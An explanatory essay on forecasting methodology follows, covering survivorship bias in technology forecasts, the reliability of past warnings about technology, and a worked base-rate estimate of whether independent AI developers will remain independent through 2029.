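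A new category may have better odds than past ones because so many people already use AI and could easily try it. But widespread AI use could also hurt the category. If general-purpose chatbots take over a specialised product's task, as Starlink took up Project Loon's goal, more people will use AI for that task while the category disappears. The forecaster should therefore decide at the outset whether the question is about the product or the task it performs.

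## Are past forecasts and past technologies a fair sample for judging AI?

A sample of past technology forecasts is fair only if it includes the forgotten ones. Reviews that tried to count every prediction in their sources found success rates between 14% and 76%, depending on the subject, the time allowed and the test of success. Samples of past technologies have a similar problem, because people usually cite feared inventions that proved harmless and leave out the dangerous ones.

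### Complete lists and famous predictions

All the forecasts a group made at one time form a founding cohort, and those still quoted are its survivors. The survivors tend to be either strikingly right or absurdly wrong. In 2014, for example, the press praised the accuracy of predictions the writer Isaac Asimov had made 50 years earlier. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, call this praise anecdotal and know of no count of how many of the predictions came true.

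Selective quotation can make the same forecasters look either prescient or foolish. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list includes satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers, but also human hibernation for months and mining with nuclear explosives.

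For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts independently score all 100 forecasts from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one), with 3 meaning "not yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the method.

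Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher rate. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes to mean they expected about that share to come true. The wording is ambiguous, but a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations supports this reading. They called those even bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities of up to 5/6, or 83%. Each of the 100 "very likely" innovations should therefore have had a better chance than that.

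Accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Forecasts about sensing, communication and information processing scored 0.87 out of 1 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. Albright's explanation for the 80% rate is that computing power was already growing steadily, and its cost falling, in 1967. If that is right, the rate is a better guide to AI forecasts that extend a steady trend than to those that depend on a new discovery.

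It also suits forecasts of AI's capabilities better than forecasts of AI's effects on society. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that Americans' predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technology itself. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on course to do so, and experts did little better than anyone else.

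### Errors of timing

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test. Each forecast gave a year for an event, and it succeeded only if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could therefore be wrong by up to three years in either direction.

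| Review | Forecasts | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts up to 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
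| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies in 2020 | A proven prototype, a product on sale or experimental use in any technologically developed country | 76%, with partial credit |

These rates are not comparable. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1967 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1990 and 2010. A technology that arrived in 1980 would therefore pass Albright's test but fail this one, while one that arrived in 2005 would fail Albright's and pass this one. Kott and Perconti's test is easier in another way because a weapon counts even if no army has adopted it. They also removed forecasters' caveats and left out vague predictions.

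Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, reports the same for forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins's result does not show that forecasters have no bias towards optimism, because Mullins calculates the error from the date when the event happened, which leaves out events that have not happened yet.

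Suppose ten forecasts each predict an event for the year 2000. Three of the events happen in 1995, three happen in 2005, and four have still not happened. Early and late errors balance among the six events that have happened. But seven of the ten forecasts were too optimistic about timing, because the four events that have not happened, which are right-censored, are also late.

Mullins's study also lacks outcomes for many of its forecasts. It took 769 forecasts from 16 documents and judged 761 clear enough to assess, but established what had happened in only 435 cases. If half of those 435 had succeeded, the success rate for all 761 could be anywhere from 29% to 71%, depending on how the other 326 turned out. The study's funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, had chosen the documents partly for their analytical rigour, so they were also a select group.

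In the review by Fye and colleagues, quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while expert forecasts had the largest share of events that eventually happened. An AI researcher's opinion may therefore be more useful for judging whether a capability will arrive than for predicting the year.

### Errors of omission

A success rate leaves out what forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti consider this a profound limitation of their study, because a country can suffer as much from a weapon it never foresaw as from investing in one that never worked.

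Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, found that only four of the 40 technologies on MIT Technology Review's first four breakthrough lists, published between 2001 and 2005, had annual sales above $10 billion by about 2015. Funk also found eight technologies that had passed $10 billion without ever appearing on the magazine's lists, including smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion) and tablet computers ($60 billion).

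The magazine therefore identified four of at least 12 large successes, or no more than a third. The true share is probably lower, because Funk did not try to find every success the magazine missed. Funk attributes the omissions to the magazine's reliance on university scientists. Many of its picks were research fields, such as metabolomics, while the eight successes it missed were mostly products and services built on better chips and faster internet connections.

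Sales are a narrow measure of importance. Natural language processing, with sales of only $1–5 billion, counts as one of the 36 that fell short, but Funk's data predate chatbots built on language models.

### An AI forecasting record with every prediction kept

The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following year's edition grades them. By July 2026 the report had graded 59 predictions, and the 2026 edition added ten more.

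| Year of prediction | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Full hits | With half credit for partial hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The authors grade their own predictions, but they leave the original wording unchanged and publish a reason for each verdict, so readers can check whether the grading was generous. Partial hits leave the most room for judgement. The hit rate is 48% if they all count as misses and 67% if they all count as hits. With half credit for partial hits, the 2025 predictions did about as well as those from 2018 (44%), though they look far worse if only full hits count.

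Most misses were errors of timing. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It did not, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Someone compiling a list of brilliant predictions might include this one but omit its one-year deadline.

The 48% depends on which events one team chose to predict, so it is not the chance that any given AI forecast will come true. The team deliberately picks unusual events and points out that it could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. The score also doesn't fall when something important happens that the team never predicted. Results varied by subject too. With half credit, predictions made up to 2024 about the AI industry scored 75%, while those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%, though each of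 those two groups had only four predictions.

### Did earlier fears about technology prove wrong?

Some people argue that AI will probably turn out to be safe, as earlier technologies did despite people's fears. In the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen traces the fear that technology will destroy us to the myth of Prometheus. In a public debate in 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that Socrates thought writing would weaken people's memories, that the Catholic Church feared it would lose control over doctrine because of printing, and that others thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 km/h.

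The objection is that every example is a technology now considered safe. This excludes passenger airships, because people who called them dangerous were right. Among safe technologies, all warnings of danger are false by definition, so the list would look the same whether most warnings about new technologies are false or only a few are. Even some of the examples are doubtful, since the Church did lose much of its control over doctrine after printing spread.

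A full list would include technologies that did serious harm. The European Environment Agency's second report on early warnings covers leaded petrol, mercury and the pesticide DDT, among other subjects. But a list of only disasters would be biased in the other direction. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the case studies in the agency's first report, from 2001, all covered hazards where there were early warnings and nobody took preventive action. All of those warnings were justified, so judging warnings from that report alone would be failure bias.

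A better test starts with a set of warnings and then checks each one. In 1977 Edward Lawless published a collection of public controversies about technology. Allan Mazur later followed up 31 of its health warnings, made between 1948 and 1971. *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 of them were valid and 13 were not. That makes 58% valid, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Someone who quoted only one of the two groups could claim that such warnings are always right or always wrong.

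Mazur's cases contradict the claim that warnings about technology are nearly always false, but 58% is not the probability that AI will cause a disaster. The sample covers health hazards that became public controversies and omits hazards that nobody noticed in time. Mazur also counted a warning as "valid" if the threat to health was real, even if it was not catastrophic. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists X-rays and oral contraceptives among the cases, and both are still in use. A technology's survival does not prove that the warnings about it were false, because people may have acted on them and made it safer.

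Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They concluded that about a third were real risks and that the evidence on another third was still uncertain. Only four met their definition of a "regulatory false positive", in which a government acted against a risk and strong evidence later showed that the risk did not exist.

The four out of 88 cases include only false alarms that led to regulation, so they do not give the overall rate of false alarms. They leave out, for example, the false alarm about a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the researchers used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks as real. Still, the result counts against relying on lists of exaggerated fears, unless the researchers were wrong about nearly all the risks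 they called real. However, the result is not independent of Mazur's, because Mazur's book was one of the main sources of the 88 cases.

### Does AI have a reference class?

Even a complete list of past technologies may be the wrong sample for the most extreme questions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction from AI has no usable reference class. They acknowledge that this is a matter of degree, because no event has a single correct reference class. A car insurer can use the records of similar drivers, and its estimate might change by 20% if it chose a different set of records. Comparable cases are harder to find for political events, and harder still for extinction caused by AI.

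People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as cases comparable to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They contrast AI with asteroid impacts. Nobody has observed one large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur.

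A good forecasting record on other subjects does not solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse than one who always gives the true probability. A record of 69 predictions therefore can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

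In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff accepts that superhuman AI is unprecedented but combines several imperfect reference classes: past inventions that might have seemed threatening, other proposed causes of human extinction, defective products, and the effect of newly arrived species on existing ones. The resulting estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Their ordinary weighted average is about 4%, while their geometric one, which gives less influence to the highest estimates, is about 0.03%.

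The class of past inventions has an extreme form of survivorship bias. No invention has caused human extinction, but if one had, nobody would be here to count it. Freitas-Groff starts from an assumption that puts the chance at 50% before any evidence and lowers it for each threatening invention that humanity has survived. After n such inventions, the estimate is

(0 + ½) / (n + 1) = 1 / (2n + 2)

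Counting ten broad categories of threatening invention gives an estimated extinction risk of 1/22, or 4.5%, while counting about 91 separate inventions gives 0.5%. The historical record is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the analyst divides it up. A record without extinction also doesn't rule out a high risk. If each of ten inventions had a 37% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still survive all ten 1% of the time, and people could look back on the record only if they had survived.

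Freitas-Groff gives more weight to the effects of new species, where humans can observe the failures. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff uses this figure but also calculates a lower one by averaging across the eight living species of great ape, including humans. The other seven are not known to have caused any extinctions, so the average is about 6% per species (50% divided by eight).

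However, that average includes only living great ape species. Adding eight extinct species that had caused no extinctions would halve it to about 3%. If some of the extinct species had wiped out others, the average could rise instead. Leaving out extinct species can therefore bias an estimate of AI risk in either direction.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, adding the missing failures to a sample is not enough, because the cases would still be irrelevant. Freitas-Groff's method makes some use of such cases, but averaging several reference classes does not remove the survivorship bias within each one. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers the results as a starting point that forecasters should adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to governments basing policy on such numbers. Their objection is much weaker when the question is whether an AI developer will last five years,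 because many companies have already faced similar risks and analysts can count the ones that closed.

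## How should a forecaster choose and build a base rate?

A base rate should come from companies that were once in the same position as the company being forecast, including those that later ended. For an independent developer of general-purpose AI models in December 2026, the available cohorts suggest about a 75% chance of still being independent at the end of 2029. Reasonable choices of data and method give estimates from about 55% to 90%, because few such developers have existed long enough to count.

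### Matching the sample to the question

A forecast about a newly founded developer needs a base rate from a founding cohort. Established developers are the wrong sample because they have all survived the early years that the new one still faces.

To make a forecast about a five-year-old developer, a forecaster should take the members of a founding cohort that reached age five and follow them forward. In the 2013 cohort of US business locations, for example, 35% of all members reached year ten, compared with 69% of those that had reached year five. The forecaster has to select companies by their position at age five, whatever happened to them afterwards, because a sample of today's ten-year-old companies would give a survival rate of 100%.

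A forecast of the industry's make-up in 2030 starts with the companies operating today and adds those that will enter by then. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 independent developers today and 15 of them last until the end of 2029. Eight more start at the beginning of each year, and a fifth of these newcomers close or sell each year. By the end of 2029 about 16 newcomers remain, since 8 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³) = 15.6. About half of the industry would then be companies that do not exist today.

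### How to build the cohort

1. Fix the question and the date. Write down what must be true, and on which day, for the answer to be yes.
2. Define entry and the starting point of the clock. If the company in the forecast already has a working model, the cohort's clock should also start at a working model.
3. Find a list made at the time. Its compilers must not have known which companies would last.
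4. Define the outcomes before looking any of them up, including purchases, mergers, hire-and-license deals and changes of business.
5. Follow every company on the list, however obscure, and note the source and date for each outcome.
6. Separate unfinished cases from missing ones. A company still independent when the records stop is right-censored. A company that the analyst cannot trace has an unknown outcome, so calculate the rate twice, once with all such companies as survivors and once with all of them as failures.
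7. Report a range that shows how far the answer depends on these choices.

Published success rates often fail at the fourth step because they don't measure the outcome the forecaster cares about. *What Matters Most?* (Jafari, Mobini Dehkordi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 13 studies that used machine learning to predict start-up success. Five predicted an exit such as a sale or stock-market listing, three predicted a further funding round, and only one predicted survival. *The Science of Startups* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023) counts a start-up as successful if it was bought, bought another company, or listed its shares. This definition includes start-ups that lost their independence in a sale but excludes profitable ones that stayed private and made no acquisitions.

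### Finding companies that have disappeared

A list on a web page may be newer than the page's date. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that many online documents change after publication but keep their original dates. A search limited to documents dated before 2020 can therefore return material shaped by the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The paper recommends archived snapshots, which preserve a page as it stood on a given day.

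Kong and colleagues also point out that failed companies get less press coverage, and that language models trained on such text may favour large, well-known survivors. A chatbot asked to name the AI developers of 2022 would therefore probably list too few failures, though it may help find details about companies the analyst has already identified.

Web archives can also date closures. When a dot-com company's website had disappeared, Goldfarb and colleagues looked for its last snapshots in the Internet Archive. Some sites still worked years after the company had closed, so they dated the closure by the last change to the page. They could not date the closure of 63 companies because the owners had blocked access to the archived pages.

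Old catalogues are useful because someone compiled them for another purpose. Gill's follow-up of expert systems began with a 1987 catalogue, and Goldfarb and colleagues cite a study of early carmakers that included only firms that had exhibited at motor shows. Forecasters could use conference programmes and early lists of language models in the same way for AI. These sources leave out companies that never had anything to show, so they measure survival from a company's first product rather than from its founding.

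Company registers record when companies are formed and dissolved, including companies that never attracted press. The registers rarely show which companies trained a language model, so they are better for tracing names from an old list than for making one. Funding records can add start-ups that raised money and closed before anyone wrote about them. In the United States, companies that raise money privately file a notice called Form D with the securities regulator, but Kaplan and Lerner (2017), in *Venture Capital Data*, note that the form gives the amount without naming the investors.

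### What venture databases miss

Commercial databases of venture investments, an obvious source for a cohort of start-ups, undercount failures. Kaplan and Lerner describe a study that checked two of them against outside records for 40 venture funds that began between 1993 and 2003. More than 20% of the companies these funds had backed were defunct, but one database, VentureXpert, listed fewer than 10% as defunct, roughly half the actual rate. Its competitor VentureSource had more accurate outcomes but left out more companies, and a closer check of two funds found that most of the missing companies had failed.

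The databases also disagreed about companies that both covered. Only 134 of these 449 companies had the same number of funding rounds in each. Both databases index companies by their latest name and seldom record earlier ones. An analyst working from an old list might fail to find a renamed company and wrongly count it as closed, which would make the survival rate look too low.

Newer databases have had less scrutiny. *Benchmarking Venture Capital Databases* compared eight databases against verified records of 339 funding rounds at 108 mostly European companies. PitchBook, Crunchbase and VentureSource had the best coverage, but large rounds were more likely to appear than small ones. Start-ups that raised a little money and soon closed are therefore the most likely to be missing.

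Records can be wrong even for a well-known company such as AI21 Labs, one of the four start-ups on the 2022 list of language-model developers. Press reports in 2025 said it had raised $300 million from Google and Nvidia. According to Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round*, the deal was never completed and the company last raised money in November 2023. Signalbase's *NVIDIA Acquires AI21 Labs* (2026), a deal-tracker entry, lists a purchase by Nvidia on 20 January 2026. But Globes' *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 Labs* cites a report that Nvidia had pulled out of the talks and that Nebius, a cloud-computing company, was negotiating instead.

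In May 2026 AI21 laid off 110 of its 180 employees and stopped developing its Jamba language models. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* cites sources saying Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for the engineering team. AI21 denied selling the company and described a commercial partnership. In November it was still operating under two of its three founders and had a new product, according to *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה*, an interview in the Israeli newspaper Globes (Gilad, 2026).

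A denial like AI21's does not settle the outcome. When AI21 earlier denied discussing an acquisition with Nvidia, Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* noted that technology giants were by then making hire-and-license deals instead of acquisitions. An analyst who has not decided in advance how to classify such a deal could record AI21 afterward as independent, acquired or defunct.

### A worked forecast for the end of 2029

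The question is whether a developer of general-purpose models that is independent in December 2026 will still be independent on 31 December 2029. A developer counts as independent if no other company controls it, its leaders have not left in a hire-and-license deal, and it has not filed for bankruptcy.

A developer that lists on the stock market still counts as independent, so Anthropic qualifies even after its November listing, which raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). When two developers merge, the one whose name and management continue counts as independent and the other as purchased. A developer that stops making its own models stays in the count, but the analyst records the change separately.

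The companies on the November 2022 list are a cohort at the same stage, since each already had a large model. All four start-ups among them (AI21, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI) were still independent at the end of 2025, just over three years later, a period that matches the length of the forecast.

Four out of four does not justify a forecast of 100%. A common estimate for small samples, where k of n companies survived, is

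(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

When all four companies in a cohort have survived, adding one imaginary company with a 50% chance of surviving gives an estimated survival rate of 4.5/5, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval still runs from 40% to 100%, because all four would survive about 2.5% of the time (0.4⁴) even if the true rate were 40%.

A broader technology cohort gives a lower figure. Among dot-com companies that had survived through 1999, Goldfarb and colleagues found that an average of 14% exited each year. At that rate, 64% (0.86³) would last three more years, but this counts purchased companies as survivors. Buyers had acquired 57 of the 376 survivors in their data, and removing the same proportion of the 64% leaves 54%.

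Two other groups give similar results if companies dropped out at a steady rate. Of the 138 dot-com companies that had raised at least $3 million, 52 were still private businesses in 2004. If the others dropped out over about five years, the three-year rate would be 56%. McCarthy and colleagues cite a study of 775 Canadian start-ups with outside investment, of which 35% were still operating after seven years. That implies 64% after three years, close to the dot-com figure that includes acquired companies. A reasonable broader base rate for remaining independent is therefore 55%.

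To combine the two cohorts, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give the older companies. Suppose, as an arbitrary weight, that they count as much as four additional AI developers, of which 55%, or 2.2, stay independent. The combined estimate is (4 + 2.2)/(4 + 4), or 78%. If the older companies counted as much as 20 developers, the estimate would be 63%.

The table repeats the calculation with other start-ups that met the entry rule or came close. It counts Aleph Alpha as independent because its merger with Cohere became public only in 2026. It also counts Stability AI as independent, although its status is unconfirmed.

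| AI companies counted | Independent after three years | Small-sample estimate | 95% interval | Combined with the broader cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four start-ups on the 2022 list | 4 of 4 | 90% | 40–100% | 78% |
| Those four, Character.AI and Aleph Alpha | 5 of 6 | 79% | 36–99.6% | 72% |
| Those six, Adept and Stability AI | 6 of 8 | 72% | 35–97% | 68% |

A forecaster could reasonably report 75%, with a range from 55% (the broader cohort alone) to 90% (the four developers alone). The range reflects the choice of cohort and method. The statistical uncertainty from counting so few AI developers is even larger.

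### How the answer moves

Changing a single definition or assumption can move the combined estimate by 8 to 16 percentage points.

| Change | AI companies counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases and hire-and-license deals count as survival | Six | 72% | 86% |
| The clock starts at the first large model instead of at the attempt to build one | Four, plus two that closed before finishing a model (invented) | 62% | 78% |
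| Stability AI counts as a failure | Eight | 68% | 60% |

The first change also raises the broader rate to 64%, because the dot-com figure now includes purchased companies. To make the second change, the analyst would need to know how many start-ups tried to build a large model but closed before they had one. The two in the table are invented because no list from the time records such companies.

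A larger sample does not remove this kind of uncertainty. Of the 788 dot-com companies that Goldfarb and colleagues studied, 48% survived to 2004. Excluding purchased companies from the survivors lowers the rate to 40%. Adding the 205 businesses that never launched, which the researchers had left out, as failures instead lowers it from 48% to 38%. The researchers also counted the 63 companies with blocked archives as closed. If all 63 had survived, the rate would be 56%.

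The end date also affects the base rate. AI21 stopped developing language models five months after the three-year period ended, too late to change the count of four out of four. If the question required a company to still be developing its own models, three of the four would qualify after four years. The small-sample estimate would then be 3.5/5, or 70%, which is equivalent to 77% over three years at a steady rate.

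### Are frontier developers too unusual?

The leading developers have far more money than earlier start-ups. Goldfarb and colleagues found no link between funding and survival, but only 1% of the companies they studied had raised more than about $69 million. Anthropic's listing alone raised more than 1,000 times that amount. A company with that much money can run losses for longer, and very few companies could afford to buy a developer that large. The dot-com survival rate is therefore probably too low for Anthropic.

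But not every developer is in that position. AI21 raised $200 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1.4 billion and still had to lay off most of its staff. Even the largest developers depend on continued interest from investors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after interest fell short of expectations. Estrada's *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said the company would not rush to list.

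Treating the richest developers as a separate reference class makes the sample even smaller. If Anthropic and OpenAI form one group, the result is two out of two, which gives an estimate of 83% and an interval from 16% to 100%. The cohort can't show how much extra money helps, so any adjustment for money has to come from evidence about the particular company.

The developers' outcomes are also correlated. In 2000, exit rates rose for dot-com companies of every age. Similarly, if investors became less enthusiastic about AI, several developers could lose their independence in the same year.

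Linked fates need not change the forecast for one developer, but they greatly affect a forecast of how many will last. Suppose there is an 80% chance of good funding conditions, in which each developer has an 85% chance of staying independent, and a 20% chance of a crash, in which each has a 35% chance. The average is 75%. With ten developers, the chance that four or fewer stay independent is 15%. If each had a separate 75% chance, it would be only 2%. (These inputs are invented.)

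For the same reason, the four developers on the 2022 list provide less information than four unrelated companies would. They all went through the same boom, but the 40–100% interval assumes their outcomes are independent, so it understates the uncertainty.

Older cohorts may also be a poor match for present conditions. A forecaster can test this by comparing several industries in their early years. Goldfarb and colleagues give yearly exit rates for four older industries, and the last column of the table converts each to a three-year rate.

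| Industry and period | Firms that exited each year | Share left after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin, 1943–54 | 5.6% | 84% |
| Tyres, 1905–20 | 10% | 73% |
| Dot-com companies, 2000–04 | 14% | 64% |
| Cars, 1900–09 | 15% | 61% |
| Television sets, 1950–52 | 15% | 61% |
| Tyres, 1921–23 | 30%, then 19% | 46% |

The two rows for tyres are the most useful because they show the same industry losing about a quarter of its firms in three years, then more than half when a shake-out began. The choice of old industry therefore matters less than judging whether a shake-out will happen before 2030. A forecaster who thinks one is likely should put survival below 75%.

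More recent developers are a closer match but have had less time. Three well-known companies, Inflection, xAI and Mistral, announced their first large models in 2023. Inflection made its deal with Microsoft in 2024, and SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. Mistral was still independent in September 2026, when it raised €3 billion, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). Adding these three to the group of six gives six out of nine, and the small-sample estimate falls from 79% to 65%. Because the three come from memory and not from a list made in 2023, they justify lowering the forecast slightly but not replacing it.

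### When evidence about the company should outweigh the base rate

A signed agreement can make the base rate almost irrelevant. Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, reports that the two developers signed a merger agreement in September, subject to regulators' approval. CFi.CN reports that the merged company will keep Cohere's name and that Aleph Alpha had already moved from frontier models to software for integrating AI. The 75% estimate no longer applies to Aleph Alpha, and the forecaster needs a different reference class to estimate how often signed mergers of this kind are completed.

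Most evidence is weaker than a signed agreement. A forecaster should weigh it by how much more common it is among companies that lose their independence than among those that keep it. Suppose 50% of developers that lose their independence first lay off most of their staff, and 5% of the others do so (both figures are invented). Such a layoff is ten times as common in the first group, so it would divide the odds of staying independent by ten. A 75% chance, or odds of 3 to 1, would fall to 0.3 to 1, or 23%.

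A forecaster should adjust less for reports of takeover talks, because healthy companies attract buyers too and many talks fail, as AI21's did with Nvidia. General signs of health can also mislead. Character.AI's score on the survival tracker rose five months before the company filed for bankruptcy.

Jafari and colleagues found that the most consistently useful predictors of start-up success were basic facts such as age and location, the quality of the investors, online popularity and funding history. Founders' backgrounds ranked somewhat lower. They suspect that some predictors rank highly only because the data are easy to obtain. The rankings do not show how far any of these facts should move a forecast.

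A forecaster should not count the same fact twice. The companies on the 2022 list had already trained large models and attracted investors, so those achievements are no reason to raise the estimate for a developer that has done the same. Anthropic's $81.3 billion does justify a higher estimate, because no company on the list had close to that much in 2022. An estimate of around 90% for Anthropic would be defensible, but the extra 15 points are a judgement about money and potential buyers that nobody has yet tested against a cohort.
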